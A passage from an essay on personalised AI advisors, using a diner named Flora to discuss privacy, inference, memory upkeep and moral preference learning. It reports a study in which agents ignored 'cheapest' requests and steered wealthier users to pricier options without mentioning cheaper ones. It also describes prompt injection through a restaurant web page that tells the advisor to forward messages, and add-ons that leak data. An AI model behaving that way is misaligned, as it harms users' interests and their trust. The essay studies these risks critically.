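Watches already record sleep, activity and stress. O'Neill and colleagues describe Savulescu and Maslen's proposal for a "moral environment monitor" that would use signals like these. It would track conditions that make its user reason badly, such as stress, lack of sleep, hormone levels and unwanted emotions. It would warn her when she was in a poor state to make a decision, so that she could postpone it or deal with the cause. It could also advise her beforehand on when to make difficult decisions, and she might eventually learn to recognise these poor states without it.

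This monitor would measure things Flora can't easily report herself, such as her hormone levels. But its warnings would help only if these conditions impaired her decisions. Checking this would require a record of her decisions and later regrets, alongside the readings from her body. That record could point to an illness or a pregnancy, and an employer could use it to argue that she was unfit for responsibility. The monitor is also useful only for decisions that can wait. A warning at the restaurant that she had slept badly wouldn't help Flora, because she would still have to order.

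Recording brain signals is the most intrusive kind of monitoring. Researchers have decoded attempted speech from a participant with paralysis, and they have decoded a small vocabulary of inner speech, but they are far from being able to read thoughts. Talebirad and colleagues argue that permission to record a brain signal should not count as permission to decode someone's attention or feelings from it. The same distinction is useful for ordinary data. Flora might let the advisor read her lunch receipts to learn what she likes without agreeing to let it infer her religion from them.

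### Inferences, attacks and bystanders

A user who shares one fact can unknowingly reveal another. For example, someone who shares sleep data may not expect the advisor to infer a health condition from it. The inference can be more sensitive than the data, so Talebirad and colleagues want any inference the system keeps to have the same protection as its source.

Wrong inferences can also do harm. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) is Google's announcement of a feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's other Google apps. It describes a man with hundreds of photos of himself at a golf course. Gemini might infer that he loves golf, when he is only there because he loves his son. He can easily correct that mistake. But if an advisor wrongly inferred that Flora was indifferent to animals and this reached someone else, she might never get the chance to correct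 it.

Every source added to an advisor gives attackers another way in and more data to steal. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the advisor will read. A restaurant's web page could contain hidden text telling the advisor to forward Flora's messages, and a badly protected advisor might obey it while looking up the menu. In Kumari's *AI memory explained* (2026), Anirban Mukherji, the head of a security company, says that once an assistant has standing access to personal data, an attacker no longer has to break into accounts one by one and can try to manipulate the assistant into acting across all of them.

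Attackers can also trick an assistant into revealing its stored history, or publish harmful add-ons for it. Talebirad and colleagues mention a demonstration by Cisco researchers that a highly ranked add-on for the personal agent OpenClaw could secretly send data elsewhere. High rankings and download counts therefore can't replace checking the code.

Flora can accept these risks for herself but not for her friends. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* tells users to ask permission before recording other people in a live chat, so Flora would have to ask everyone at the table and switch the microphone off if anyone said no. Email raises the same problem, because her inbox is full of messages other people wrote only for her.

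### Behaving differently because someone is watching

Observation can also change what people do. Talebirad and colleagues cite a review of 138 randomised studies in which prompting people to monitor their progress towards a goal helped them achieve it, especially when they recorded or reported the results. This effect is useful to Flora if she wants to eat less meat and has asked the advisor to keep count. But being watched is worse for her if she orders the quinoa to look good, or avoids reading about hunting because she doesn't want it in her record.

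Behaviour that changes under observation is also weaker evidence of what the user wants. In the earlier example, a Flora who puts taste first orders a meatless dish 27% of the time, and three meatless lunches in a row raise the probability of "animals first" from 0.30 to 0.90. If being watched makes the taste-first Flora order a meatless dish 50% of the time, while the animals-first Flora still does so 73% of the time, three meatless lunches should raise the probability only to 0.57. An advisor that ignored its own effect on her would wrongly put it at 0.90.

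There is some evidence that users hold back. Talebirad and colleagues describe a trial lasting several weeks in which people used a chatbot that took their circumstances into account. Participants told it less because they had privacy concerns and were reluctant to criticise it, and that reluctance also meant they corrected it less. The trial doesn't show whether people also avoid doing things because an advisor is watching. Nor does the week-long study of Coco, the desktop assistant. Shao and colleagues collected only participants' reactions to suggestions and their requests for help, so the results wouldn't show whether someone had kept a medical website off the screen all week.

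### Why moral data is especially sensitive

O'Neill and colleagues argue that a moral advisor needs some of the most sensitive information there is about a person. It may hold her judgements about controversial cases, her past actions, her intentions, and patterns in her thinking that she hasn't noticed herself. Plenty of people would like to see this information. A landlord might want to know whether a tenant respects property, and someone who is engaged might want to know whether their partner secretly thinks occasional cheating is fine. Lenders, divorce lawyers, police forces and governments would have their own uses for it, and criminals could use it for blackmail.

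The chapter also draws on psychological research finding that people regard morality as central to who someone is and tolerate moral disagreement less than other kinds. Learning that Flora dislikes jazz would have little effect on her colleagues, but some of them might treat her differently if they learned that she thinks eating meat is seriously wrong, or that she once thought so and stopped caring.

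A moral advisor would gather the moral views that people already reveal in posts, donations and conversation into one record, which outsiders might presume to be reliable. O'Neill and colleagues accept that others have always been able to learn about a person's values piecemeal, through rumour, behaviour and what the person tells them. The advisor's record would also include doubts that Flora has never mentioned to anyone. Many countries protect related facts, such as religious affiliation and voting records, but a record of someone's moral reasoning could reveal both.

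People who never use the advisor are exposed too. Developers may need moral data from many people to build it, and others can then apply patterns among its users to everyone else. Suppose that 30% of an advisor's users put animals first, but 60% of those who buy oat milk do. Anyone who knows this and learns that Flora's friend buys oat milk can raise their estimate of the chance that he puts animals first from 30% to 60%, even though he has never used the advisor. If they treat everyone who buys oat milk as putting animals first, they will be wrong about 40% of them. O'Neill and colleagues worry that this could lead to discrimination against groups that nobody had thought of as groups.

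Most of these harms are predictions, since the chapter describes systems that did not yet exist in 2022. Their likelihood also depends on the advisor's scope. An advisor that helps only with lunch needs Flora's views on animals and the climate, but does not need to store her views on abortion or infidelity. Someone could still use the correlations to guess those views from her views on food, but she could deny a guess more easily than a transcript. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that there is reason to be wary of highly personalised moral advisors until engineering, law and social norms offer better protection. That seems right for an advisor meant to cover the whole of someone's moral life, but too strict for one that only helps choose lunch.

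### When the advisor works against its user

In the cases so far, the harm came from outsiders or honest mistakes. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a personal agent might itself use what it knows against the user's economic interests. The researchers had 13 language models recommend flights, health insurance and computer science PhD programmes in about 325,000 trials.

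The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, one for every combination of five attributes: good or bad finances, senior or junior employment, good or poor health, a stable or disrupted life, and a rich or poor neighbourhood. The users made identical requests, such as mentioning a meeting in Chicago, and the agents chose from the same 200 options at the same fixed prices. An agent could therefore treat users with good and bad finances differently only by recommending different options. The researchers measured the gap between the average prices of the options it recommended to these two groups.

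Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users in every type of decision that gave usable results, though nobody had told the models to consider wealth. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gaps overall, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5 had gaps of $92 for flights and $122 a month for insurance.

These gaps don't prove that anyone was harmed. Richer travellers may prefer more comfortable seats, and poorer ones may be glad to see cheap flights first. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that the agents didn't adjust equally in both directions. Compared with recommendations made without personal information, the recommended insurance cost $172 a month more for wealthier users and only $14 less for poorer ones.

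Requests for the cheapest flight are a better test because the user has said what she wants. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthier users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the most striking evidence of agents overriding an instruction comes from one fairly old model. But agents that recommended a more expensive flight usually didn't mention that a cheaper one existed, so a user would have had trouble noticing that her request had been ignored. Setting a maximum price in dollars nearly removed the gap for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking for "nothing over $15" at the restaurant would probably protect Flora better than asking for "something cheap".

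The agents did not need a financial profile. In some trials they could read only the user's emails, and the researchers limited how many they could open:

| What the agent could read | Flight gap, Claude Opus 4.8 | Flight gap, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Email subject lines only | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| Two emails | $248 | $175 |
| The whole inbox | $59 | $91 |
| A profile of the user | $198 | $177 |

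Limiting how much the agents could read did not reliably make them safer. When Gemini could open only two emails, it opened both of the financial ones in 97% of trials. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that the rest of the inbox diluted the financial information when the agent could read everything. A user who restricted her advisor to a few emails might therefore do worse than one who let it read them all, although a leak would expose more of the second user's information.

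The study used invented users who were clearly rich or clearly poor and who each made a single request. Real finances are less clear-cut, which might shrink the effect. The researchers also didn't try telling the agents to ignore wealth, which would be easy to do but might not work. They didn't test moral views either, but an agent could use these in much the same way. If Flora asked for the cheapest lunch, an advisor with a record of her sympathy for animals might recommend an expensive free-range dish and not mention the cheaper lentil soup.

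### Keeping the data on the device

One remedy is to process personal data on the user's own computer or phone. Coco's observer runs on a single high-end graphics card, and the screenshots never leave the machine. It drops screenshots nearly identical to earlier ones and learns while the user is away, so that an ordinary model can keep up.

Some of the user's data may still leave her devices. Coco's observer passes stored context about her to the agent that prepares the help, so her privacy also depends on where that agent runs and which services it contacts. Local storage also means that a thief or a jealous partner who gets into her devices may find everything in one place.

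On-device processing mainly protects against the company that provides the advisor and against attacks on its servers. It doesn't protect the friends whom Flora records, or stop an advisor from using her data against her. Participants in the Coco study ran Qwen3.5-9B on their own machines. When Priyanshu and colleagues ran the same model locally, the flights it recommended to wealthier users were $138 more expensive.

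### What users can switch off

Another remedy is to let users decide which sources the advisor may read. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, blocking the financial part of the profile cut flight gaps from between $92 and $198 to $17 or less. Blocking other parts usually left the gap unchanged or widened it. For example, blocking employment data raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%. So permissions can work, but the user has to know which source matters, and it might not be the one she expects. She would also have to block the same information everywhere, since her finances appear in her emails as well as in her profile.

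Google's Personal Intelligence feature is off by default, and users choose which apps to connect. According to Google, these can be Photos, YouTube history, Search services (which include Maps and Shopping) and Workspace (which includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive). The choices are fairly coarse. One switch covers all of Workspace, so if Flora wants Gemini to have her lunch times from Calendar, she has to give it access to her email too. To connect Photos, she must first turn on face grouping and let Google estimate where her pictures were taken.

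On a phone, Gemini may also collect call and message logs, contacts and what is on the screen, depending on its permissions. According to Woodward, Google doesn't train its models directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, but it does train them on things like prompts and Gemini's responses, after filtering or obscuring personal data.

Google's Keep Activity setting controls whether the company saves a user's chats and uses them to improve its AI. Under rules published in spring 2026, a user who turns it off also loses Personal Intelligence. Google still keeps her chats for 72 hours and may use human reviewers to protect the service. If she leaves the setting on, Google deletes her activity after 18 months unless she chooses another period. But it keeps chats that people have reviewed for up to three years, separated from her account, even if she deletes her own copy.

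Correcting the assistant can also reduce a user's privacy. If she has turned Keep Activity off but sends feedback on an answer, Google collects the last 24 hours of her chats with the assistant, including any content from connected apps. Trained staff review this material, and Google may keep it for up to three years. If an advisor depended on corrections like these, she would have to reveal more each time she corrected a mistake.

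It also takes some effort to make Gemini forget a fact that came from a connected app. The user has to disconnect the app and delete every chat that mentions the fact. If she does only one, Gemini may find the fact again in the other place.

Apple puts more emphasis on where it processes the data. Its new assistant, Siri AI, released on September 14, 2026, can draw on messages, emails, photos and whatever is on the screen. It can also search other companies' apps if their developers have connected them to Spotlight, Apple's search index. Apple (2026) states that this index works entirely on the device. Larger models run on servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple says that these servers don't store personal data, that nobody, including Apple, can access it, and that outside experts can verify this. Apple's June announcement lists no switches for individual sources. In the same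 announcement, Apple said that Siri AI would not initially be available on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, though Mac users there would get it.

Kumari includes Meta among the companies whose new features draw on personal material such as emails, messages and photos. She reports that Meta lets users manage what its assistant can access or remember, but doesn't list the sources or the settings. Sriram Subramanya, a software executive she quotes, points out that a list of saved memories may not show everything. Users often can't see logs or the numerical representations that a system uses to personalise its answers, and they can rarely check whether the delete button removes them.

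### Learning what the user wants to keep private

Few people want to spend an evening going through these settings, so an advisor could try to learn its user's privacy preferences and manage the settings for her. *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this based on contextual integrity, the theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting. For example, it is appropriate for Flora's doctor to know her weight, but not for her landlord to know it. The theory describes each flow by who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared.

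In the proposal, the user has a hidden score for each use of her data in each setting, which is positive if the benefit to her outweighs the risk. The advisor explains the trade-off and learns her scores from her responses, the same way it learned her lunch preferences. It consults her again only when it is very uncertain or the situation is new.

But this also takes data. The advisor could learn from Flora's answers, from the permissions she has given other apps, or from the way she rephrases a question more vaguely after the advisor uses something personal. Zhang, Li and colleagues even mention physiological signals. A record of what someone hides can reveal as much as the hidden things themselves. If Flora blocks the advisor from messages about one clinic and nothing else, the block reveals that the clinic matters.

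General information about a person is a poor substitute. The paper reports doubts that age, gender and education predict privacy choices well, and it reports no evidence that a widely used index of privacy attitudes predicts how people react to particular situations. Researchers have had more success asking about concrete scenarios, as in one study that asked 1,007 people about 380 ways internet-connected devices might use data. But predictions from such surveys don't transfer easily to other settings, so a model of what people share with a smart speaker might not apply to a moral advisor.

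A privacy assistant could notify Flora that the advisor wants her calendar, recommend that she refuse, or decide for her. Notifications leave the decision to her, but people who receive too many tend to stop paying attention, which researchers call privacy fatigue. Automatic decisions save her the most work, but she can't take information back once someone else has it. Under the rule used for ordering her lunch, the assistant should therefore share information without asking only if it is very sure she would agree. Otherwise, it could recommend a choice and wait for her answer, or withhold the information. Zhang, Li and colleagues have not tested their proposal on users, so their paper doesn't show which option people would prefer.

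### How access widens and narrows

Users needn't settle all of this on the first day. Talebirad and colleagues describe a loop they call cooperative observation, in which the advisor acts on what it can see and the user judges the result. The user then decides whether to add a source, keep things as they are, reduce the detail or withdraw access. If Flora's advisor makes good suggestions from what she tells it, she may connect her calendar. She may then disconnect everything if it brings up her doctor's appointment in front of her friends.

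The loop is hard to start because the advisor needs personal information to be useful, and the user wants to see that it is useful before she provides any. In the chatbot trial, participants who said more about their circumstances got more relevant suggestions, but inaccurate suggestions discouraged some participants from using the chatbot. Talebirad and colleagues suggest that an advisor might need many successes to earn access to a source but lose it after one serious failure.

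Talebirad and colleagues have only slight evidence of their own. The one researcher who used their prototype connected a calendar first, then a list of deadlines and later some financial information, but such an enthusiastic user would probably have added sources anyway. Continued sharing also doesn't prove that the user benefits. Talebirad and colleagues call an expansion of access "extractive" if it does not make the user better off on reflection, even if she agreed to it.

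The loop also works only for harms the user notices. If the advisor asks fewer questions after Flora connects her email, she will feel the benefit within a day. A leak may come years later, if at all, and she may never find out that the advisor has been recommending more expensive dishes since it read her payslip. So she will tend to share more than she would if she could see all the consequences. Talebirad and colleagues want personal agents to record what information they accessed and what they did with it, so that users can inspect the record, but this would help Flora only if she read it.

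## How is the user model kept up to date, and who does the work?

Suppose Flora's user model contains the entry "prefers beef for lunch", but she turned beef down today. The entry could have failed for any of four reasons, each requiring a different fix.

The advisor may have inferred the entry wrongly. For example, the user's last three lunches may have been work meetings where her manager ordered beef for everyone. The advisor then has to delete the entry and stop counting those meals as evidence, or it could infer the same thing again.

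The entry may be true only in some contexts. If Flora eats beef with her colleagues but not with the friends who argue about factory farming, the advisor should add that condition to the entry instead of deleting it.

Flora may have changed, which is called drift. In that case, her old orders were good evidence when she placed them, so the advisor should replace the entry and give those orders less weight.

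Or the advisor may have changed Flora, for example by suggesting beef all winter until she got used to it. Trusting her most recent orders would then make matters worse. The advisor needs evidence free of its own influence, such as what she orders when it suggests nothing, and it has to ask whether she welcomes the change.

An advisor that confuses these causes can do a lot of pointless work. If it mistook the effect of Flora's two sets of companions for drift, it would rewrite the entry every time she switched from one set to the other.

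*Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI companions, gives examples of the first three from its interviews. One participant often confided in their companion, which wrongly inferred that they wanted a listener rather than guidance. Another was sometimes outgoing, but their companion assumed they were introverted in every situation. A third type of complaint was about outdated facts, such as a cold from weeks earlier. What people want from an advisor can also change over time. In the chatbot trial that Talebirad and colleagues describe, participants first wanted ideas for things to do, and later wanted help planning, tracking and keeping to their goals.

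### What it takes to maintain 200 entries

Take an invented user model with 200 entries, all correct today, each with a 2% chance a month of going out of date. After a year, the number of stale entries is about

200 × (1 − 0.98¹²) ≈ 43.

Flora doesn't know which 43 entries are stale, so she would have to review all 200, which would take 33 minutes at ten seconds each. Entries would start going stale again the next day. To keep the number of stale entries below ten, she would have to repeat the review every eleven weeks, which would take more than two and a half hours a year.

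The advisor could instead ask her to confirm an entry only when a decision depends on it. If it asks once a week and each confirmation takes ten seconds, she spends less than nine minutes a year on maintenance. It can choose which entries to check by the rule it used for ordering lunch, which was to ask unless it was 90% sure. An entry that was certainly right when the advisor recorded it has a probability of 0.98ⁿ of still being right after *n* months, which falls below 0.9 after a little over five months. The advisor would therefore rely on a three-month-old entry but check a year-old one.

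Real entries go out of date at different rates. A nut allergy may last for life, while one participant in *Before Bringing It Up* thought a week was long enough to remember a passing mood. Checking on demand can also miss entries that hide options. If the model wrongly says that Flora avoids fish, the advisor never considers the salmon, so no decision seems to depend on the entry. We also don't know how many such questions people would put up with. None of the participants in *Before Bringing It Up* argued against being asked before the companion used a memory, but the paper points out that this doesn't show they would want to be asked every time.

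### Discounting old evidence and detecting a change

The simplest way to handle drift is to give old evidence less weight. Suppose Flora orders beef at 20 lunches in a row and then comes to put animals first. With the earlier prior of 0.3 and reliability of 1, an advisor that weighted every lunch equally would need 21 meatless orders in a row before it rated "animals first" more likely than not. If each lunch lost a tenth of its weight with each new one, the advisor would need only seven.

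But discounting also throws away good evidence if Flora hasn't changed. At that rate, all her lunches together never count for more than ten new ones. The advisor would also forget things just because they hadn't come up. If she said in January that she wouldn't eat factory-farmed chicken, and she hasn't had a chance to refuse it since, her silence doesn't mean she has changed her mind.

Another option is to keep the full record and look for signs of a change. A standard method, called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running score. While the user model says that Flora puts taste first, each meatless lunch adds a point and each meat lunch takes one away, but the score never goes below zero. When it reaches a chosen level, the advisor raises an alarm. With the same reliability of 1, the average waits, starting from a score of zero, are:

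| Alarm level | Lunches until a false alarm, if she hasn't changed | Lunches until the alarm, if she has |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 3 |
| 3 | 59 | 5 |
| 4 | 175 | 7 |
| 5 | 494 | 10 |

At five lunches a week, an alarm level of 2 would catch a real change within a week but raise a false alarm about once a month. A level of 5 would raise a false alarm only about every two years, but Flora would get two weeks of bad recommendations after a real change. That looks like a good tradeoff, but only if her choices are fairly consistent. No alarm level works well for someone with a reliability of 0.2. A level of 5 would then take about 22 lunches to catch a real change and would raise a false alarm every 45 lunches.

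False alarms do less harm if the advisor asks a question instead of rewriting the entry. The advisor can also learn from Flora's answer which of the four causes is at work, which it can't learn by counting her lunches. For example, asking "Have you gone off beef, or is it just today?" would distinguish drift from a passing exception.

### Keeping the evidence with the entry

If the advisor stores the reasons for an entry, it is more likely to work out why the entry failed. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Meta uses to do this for recommendations on Instagram and Facebook. A language model suggests interests in ordinary words, such as "painting". The system searches the user's own history for events that support each suggestion, and drops the suggestion if there are too few. When the same events support two interests, the system can treat them as duplicates.

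An inferred interest may expire as the evidence for it weakens. If the user adds or removes an interest, the system stores her decision separately, and later inferences can't override it. In a review, 393 users judged about 88.5% of 7,261 interests accurate. They rated only the interests the system showed them, which were a ranked selection from a longer list.

Giving corrections priority saves Flora from repeating them, but it also leaves her as the only one who can keep them current. If she removed beef from her profile in January and started eating it again in June, she would have to remember to reverse the correction. Users' own statements can become outdated like any other information, so an advisor should occasionally confirm those too.

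The evidence can also mislead if the advisor helped create it. Each time Flora orders beef because the advisor suggested it, the order counts as new evidence for "prefers beef", so the entry may never expire. The advisor should therefore record whether it suggested the dish, and give the order less weight if it did.

Storing a correction doesn't guarantee that recommendations will change. At Meta, separate parts of the system have to find videos that match a newly added interest, rank them high enough and reserve places for them. When Guo and colleagues removed these three parts one after another in a randomised test, same-day delivery of matching videos fell by 8.7, 11.1 and 13.7 percentage points.

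Some systems update their user model without keeping readable entries. The assistant in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* adapts by "activation steering", which adjusts the language model's internal activity in response to simple feedback, without retraining the model. The user has to do very little, but Flora would have trouble finding out what the assistant had inferred about her, or undoing one inference without affecting the others.

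### Do assistants notice that something has changed?

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, Findings of the ACL, 2026) tested an assistant's memory using simulated conversations. Ten invented professionals talked to the assistant over a week, a month or a quarter. In the quarterly version, each had almost 2,000 conversations on average, which made about 1,170 changes to what the assistant should remember. Of these changes, 18% updated an earlier fact or preference and 19% deleted one. The assistant then had to recall information, reason from it or make a recommendation.

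Most earlier tests checked only whether an answer contained the right information. Uddin and colleagues also took marks off for outdated information. Let *P* be the share of the required current items that the answer includes, *F* the share of the outdated items that it correctly leaves out, and *λ* the number of outdated items divided by the number of all items checked. The score is

max(0, *P* − *λ*(1 − *F*)).

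Suppose an answer should include three current preferences and leave out an old one. If it includes all four, *P* is 1, *F* is 0 and *λ* is 0.25, so it scores 0.75 instead of full marks.

The researchers tested four language models, which read as much of the conversation history as they could take in, and six memory agents, which store information and look it up later. On recommendations after a quarter, the best language model, GPT-5.2, scored 53 out of 100, and the memory agents scored between 34 and 46. Across all three tasks, the penalty for outdated information cut the memory agents' scores by about 12% after a week and 29% after a quarter. For the language models, the penalty shrank as the conversations got longer, but only because the history no longer fitted into what they could read, so they lost current information along with the old.

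Uddin and colleagues also examined 25 bad recommendations by the memory agent that did best on that task. In 16, the agent had failed to forget outdated information, and in seven it had found only some of the relevant preferences. It recommended a historical biography to one user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

Newer systems may well do better. All six memory agents wrote their answers with GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, and newer models have overtaken the four language models. But the simulated users stated their changes openly, which made the test easier than real life in that respect, since someone like Flora may never mention that she has stopped eating beef.

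*STALE* (2026) tests how models handle changes that users only imply, using 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions. Flora might mention, for instance, that she has begun volunteering at a sanctuary for rescued cattle. Models could recognise that a memory was out of date and still fail to act on the new information. Questions that assumed the old fact was still true easily misled them. Changes that affected other memories were especially hard. If Flora moved to another city, her usual lunch place and her route to work would go out of date too, though she had mentioned neither. The paper's own memory system did substantially better by looking for conflicts when it stored new information, before anyone asked a question.

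How strictly a test treats old information can affect which system scores best. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) prints the marking instructions for part of LongMemEval, an older test, which accept an answer that gives the old information along with the new. That standard is sensible for a question about where Flora works, since mentioning her last job does no harm, but it could also pass an advisor that recommended both her old favourite dish and her new one. In the monthly version of Uddin and colleagues' test, the agent Nemori scored below two rivals when only the presence of current information counted, and above both after the penalty for old information.

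### ChatGPT's automatic upkeep

OpenAI has moved much of this work from the user to the system. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, saved notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something. These notes tended to become outdated. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reviews past chats and revises what ChatGPT remembers. It released a more capable version in 2026.

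In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT with the older kind of memory might keep recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home. Dreaming is meant to update the memory from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July ...". OpenAI reports a substantial improvement on its own tests of questions where the passage of time affects the answer.

A trip is a fairly easy case because the memory itself contains a rough expiry date. Flora's preference for beef has no end date. If she changes her mind and never mentions it to ChatGPT, going through her old chats won't reveal the change, however often the process runs.

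Users can check the result in a memory summary. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says they can type a correction, or highlight a passage and correct it. ChatGPT may also show sources below an answer, such as a past chat or email that contributed to it, and users can sometimes mark a source as not relevant. This could help Flora trace a bad lunch suggestion to a wrong inference. But the summary can omit details that ChatGPT may still use, and the sources may not show everything that shaped the answer.

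Getting an advisor to forget information can take users more work than correcting it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes it refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. As with Gemini, fully removing a saved memory means deleting the memory itself, the chat in which the user first shared the information, and any mention of it in other chats, files or connected apps.

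Users also do some of the upkeep. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of someone who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may take the remark into account, but it doesn't remember every detail of past chats, so OpenAI advises people to save anything they always want it to keep in mind. Flora would have to decide in advance that factory-farmed chicken is one of those things.

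### Who corrects the profile?

Most of what ChatGPT stores comes from its own inferences. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memory entries in chat histories donated by ChatGPT users and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found a share of 4.6% in 7,051 entries from users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Both studies searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed less direct requests, and both looked mainly at the older saved memories.

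These inferences were mostly sound. When Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the entries with the users' histories, it rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased and 14% as logical inferences. The other 9% had weak or no support, although some may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user liked Nirvana, which is likely but not certain. At that rate, a user model with 200 entries would contain 18 doubtful ones before any became outdated. Zaman and Hoque also found passing complaints stored without a time limit, such as a cough and an evening fever recorded as something the user "experiences".

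Of the 65 people in Dash and colleagues' study who had memory entries, 25 had explicitly asked ChatGPT for at least one. The other 40 apparently left all the updating to ChatGPT, though some may have deleted entries in the settings, which this count wouldn't include.

People who want to correct a system tend to do it in conversation. In a survey reported in *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 16 of 17 chatbot users said they would send a correction in a follow-up message, and only six said they would edit the earlier message. The sample was tiny and consisted mostly of researchers and programmers, who probably know more about editing tools than most people. An advisor should therefore treat "I don't eat that any more" as a correction to the user model, without expecting Flora to open a settings page.

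Even people who look at their profile can miss things. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), most participants seemed satisfied with a page describing what the system had learned about their preferences, but one largely overlooked the menu for viewing other profiles. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites research showing that users often don't fully know what an AI system remembers and are surprised by what it has kept.

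*On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) argues that people could use a readable profile to record aspirations that their past behaviour doesn't show. Flora could write "I want to eat less beef" while her orders still suggested the opposite. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) tested the effect of such edits by having a language model add a new preference to the profiles of 200 users. The recommendations shifted towards the new preference at once, whereas without an editable profile a user would first have had to change her behaviour drastically. But no real person made these edits, so the test doesn't show how many people would make the effort to edit their profiles.

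They may also differ in what they want done with an outdated entry. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who set up their own chatbots, some participants wanted to remove past conversations, one wanted to keep everything, and another wanted to block certain memories and reactivate them later. Flora might well want to keep a record that she used to eat beef, to see how her views had changed, as long as the advisor stopped using it to choose her lunch.

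Users who never correct the user model rely on the system to maintain it, and they can't easily tell whether it does. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, gave nine colleagues an AI companion called Lita for about a month. Lita was supposed to combine each new observation about a user with earlier ones and grow more confident when they agreed. This never happened, because the code separated words at spaces and the Japanese entries had none. Lita discarded 73.6% of its observations about users' habits and never became more confident in any of them. Participants could list what Lita had stored about them, but the list didn't show what it had discarded.

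Afterwards, users still rated the advisor's memory of earlier conversations, which worked, at 67% of the scale, and its understanding of their interests at the midpoint. They gave it only 24% for making them feel understood, so they sensed that something was missing. Ikeda and Ishikawa themselves found the fault only months later, when they audited the code and the records.

A designer therefore has to plan for a Flora who never opens her profile. If nothing in it expires, the advisor will keep recommending beef based on what she wanted last year. If everything expires quickly, it will forget the chicken as well, and she will have to explain her preferences again. The designer could spare her most of both problems by setting expiry dates to suit each kind of entry and having the advisor check with her before it uses an old entry to decide anything important. She would still have to answer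 those questions, but each would take only a few seconds.

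## Can moral preferences be learned in the same way?

A question that takes Flora a few seconds to answer is useful only if her answer still holds next week. It probably will if the advisor asks whether she likes coriander. But she may never have thought about whether a salmon's life counts for less than a cow's before the advisor asks. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites studies in which people's moral judgements shifted with the wording of a question and the order in which they read the cases.

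Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examined what this means for active learning, the general name for methods that use earlier answers to choose the next question. Maximising expected information gain is one example. They argue that these methods rely on three assumptions:

- The person's preferences are stable, and the order of the questions doesn't affect them.
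- The model has the right form to represent how the person decides.
- The person's answers contain little noise.

They use "moral preferences" to mean a person's views about the right thing to do when a choice could seriously harm others. They accept that the assumptions can also fail for other preferences, but a bad film recommendation does much less damage than a bad decision about who gets a transplant.

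### How the assumptions can fail

People often work out what they think about an unfamiliar problem while answering questions about it, so their first answers may not match their later ones even if their underlying values stay the same. Flora could believe throughout that animals matter and still be unsure how this applies to a free-range chicken. Active learning can make the effect of question order worse. If another diner with the same views happens to give a different first answer, the advisor will ask her different questions, which may push her later answers in a different direction. The advisor could then end up with two different models of the same preferences.

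Most models score an option by adding up its weighted features, as in the earlier example with taste and animal welfare. In his 1988 article "The Additive Fallacy", the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that adding up separate weights can't always settle whether an act is right, because the importance of one consideration can depend on the others.

Noise is a particular problem for active learning because people are least consistent on the questions it tends to select. If an advisor asked Flora to choose between lentils and foie gras, she would answer reliably, but the advisor would learn almost nothing. It would learn more about her exact weights from a choice between two dishes she finds nearly equal, but she might easily answer that question differently tomorrow.

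### Testing the assumptions on simulated people

Keswani and colleagues tested this on groups of 50 simulated people. Most scored options by a weighted sum of up to 15 features, with random weights. They answered 5 to 50 questions about which of two options they preferred. The researchers fitted a weighted-sum model to each person's answers, then measured how often it predicted that person's choice in 1,000 new comparisons.

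They compared random questions with two active methods. One asked about the pair that the current model rated closest to a tie. The other, a Bayesian method, asked the question with the highest expected information gain. When all three assumptions held, both active methods did better than random questions. The researchers then broke the assumptions one at a time:

| What went wrong | Active questions compared with random ones |
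|---|---|
| Preferences changed, 5 features | The Bayesian method often moved ahead again within 10 to 20 questions |
| Preferences changed after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Often no better, and sometimes worse, for the remaining questions |
| The person used if-then rules, few features | No better, and sometimes worse |
| The person used if-then rules, many features | The Bayesian method was slightly better after 30 questions |
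| The person used features missing from the model | The advantage shrank as more features were missing |
| Random error affected each answer | The Bayesian method was better, even with a lot of error |
| The person's weights varied from question to question | About the same, unless the variation was small |

Active questions did worst after a late change in a complicated set of preferences. By then the person had given 20 or 30 answers that no longer applied. These answers distorted the fitted model under every method, but the active methods also used them to choose the next question, so they kept asking questions suited to the old preferences. The active methods did well after milder changes, such as when the person dropped the minor features and kept the four most important.

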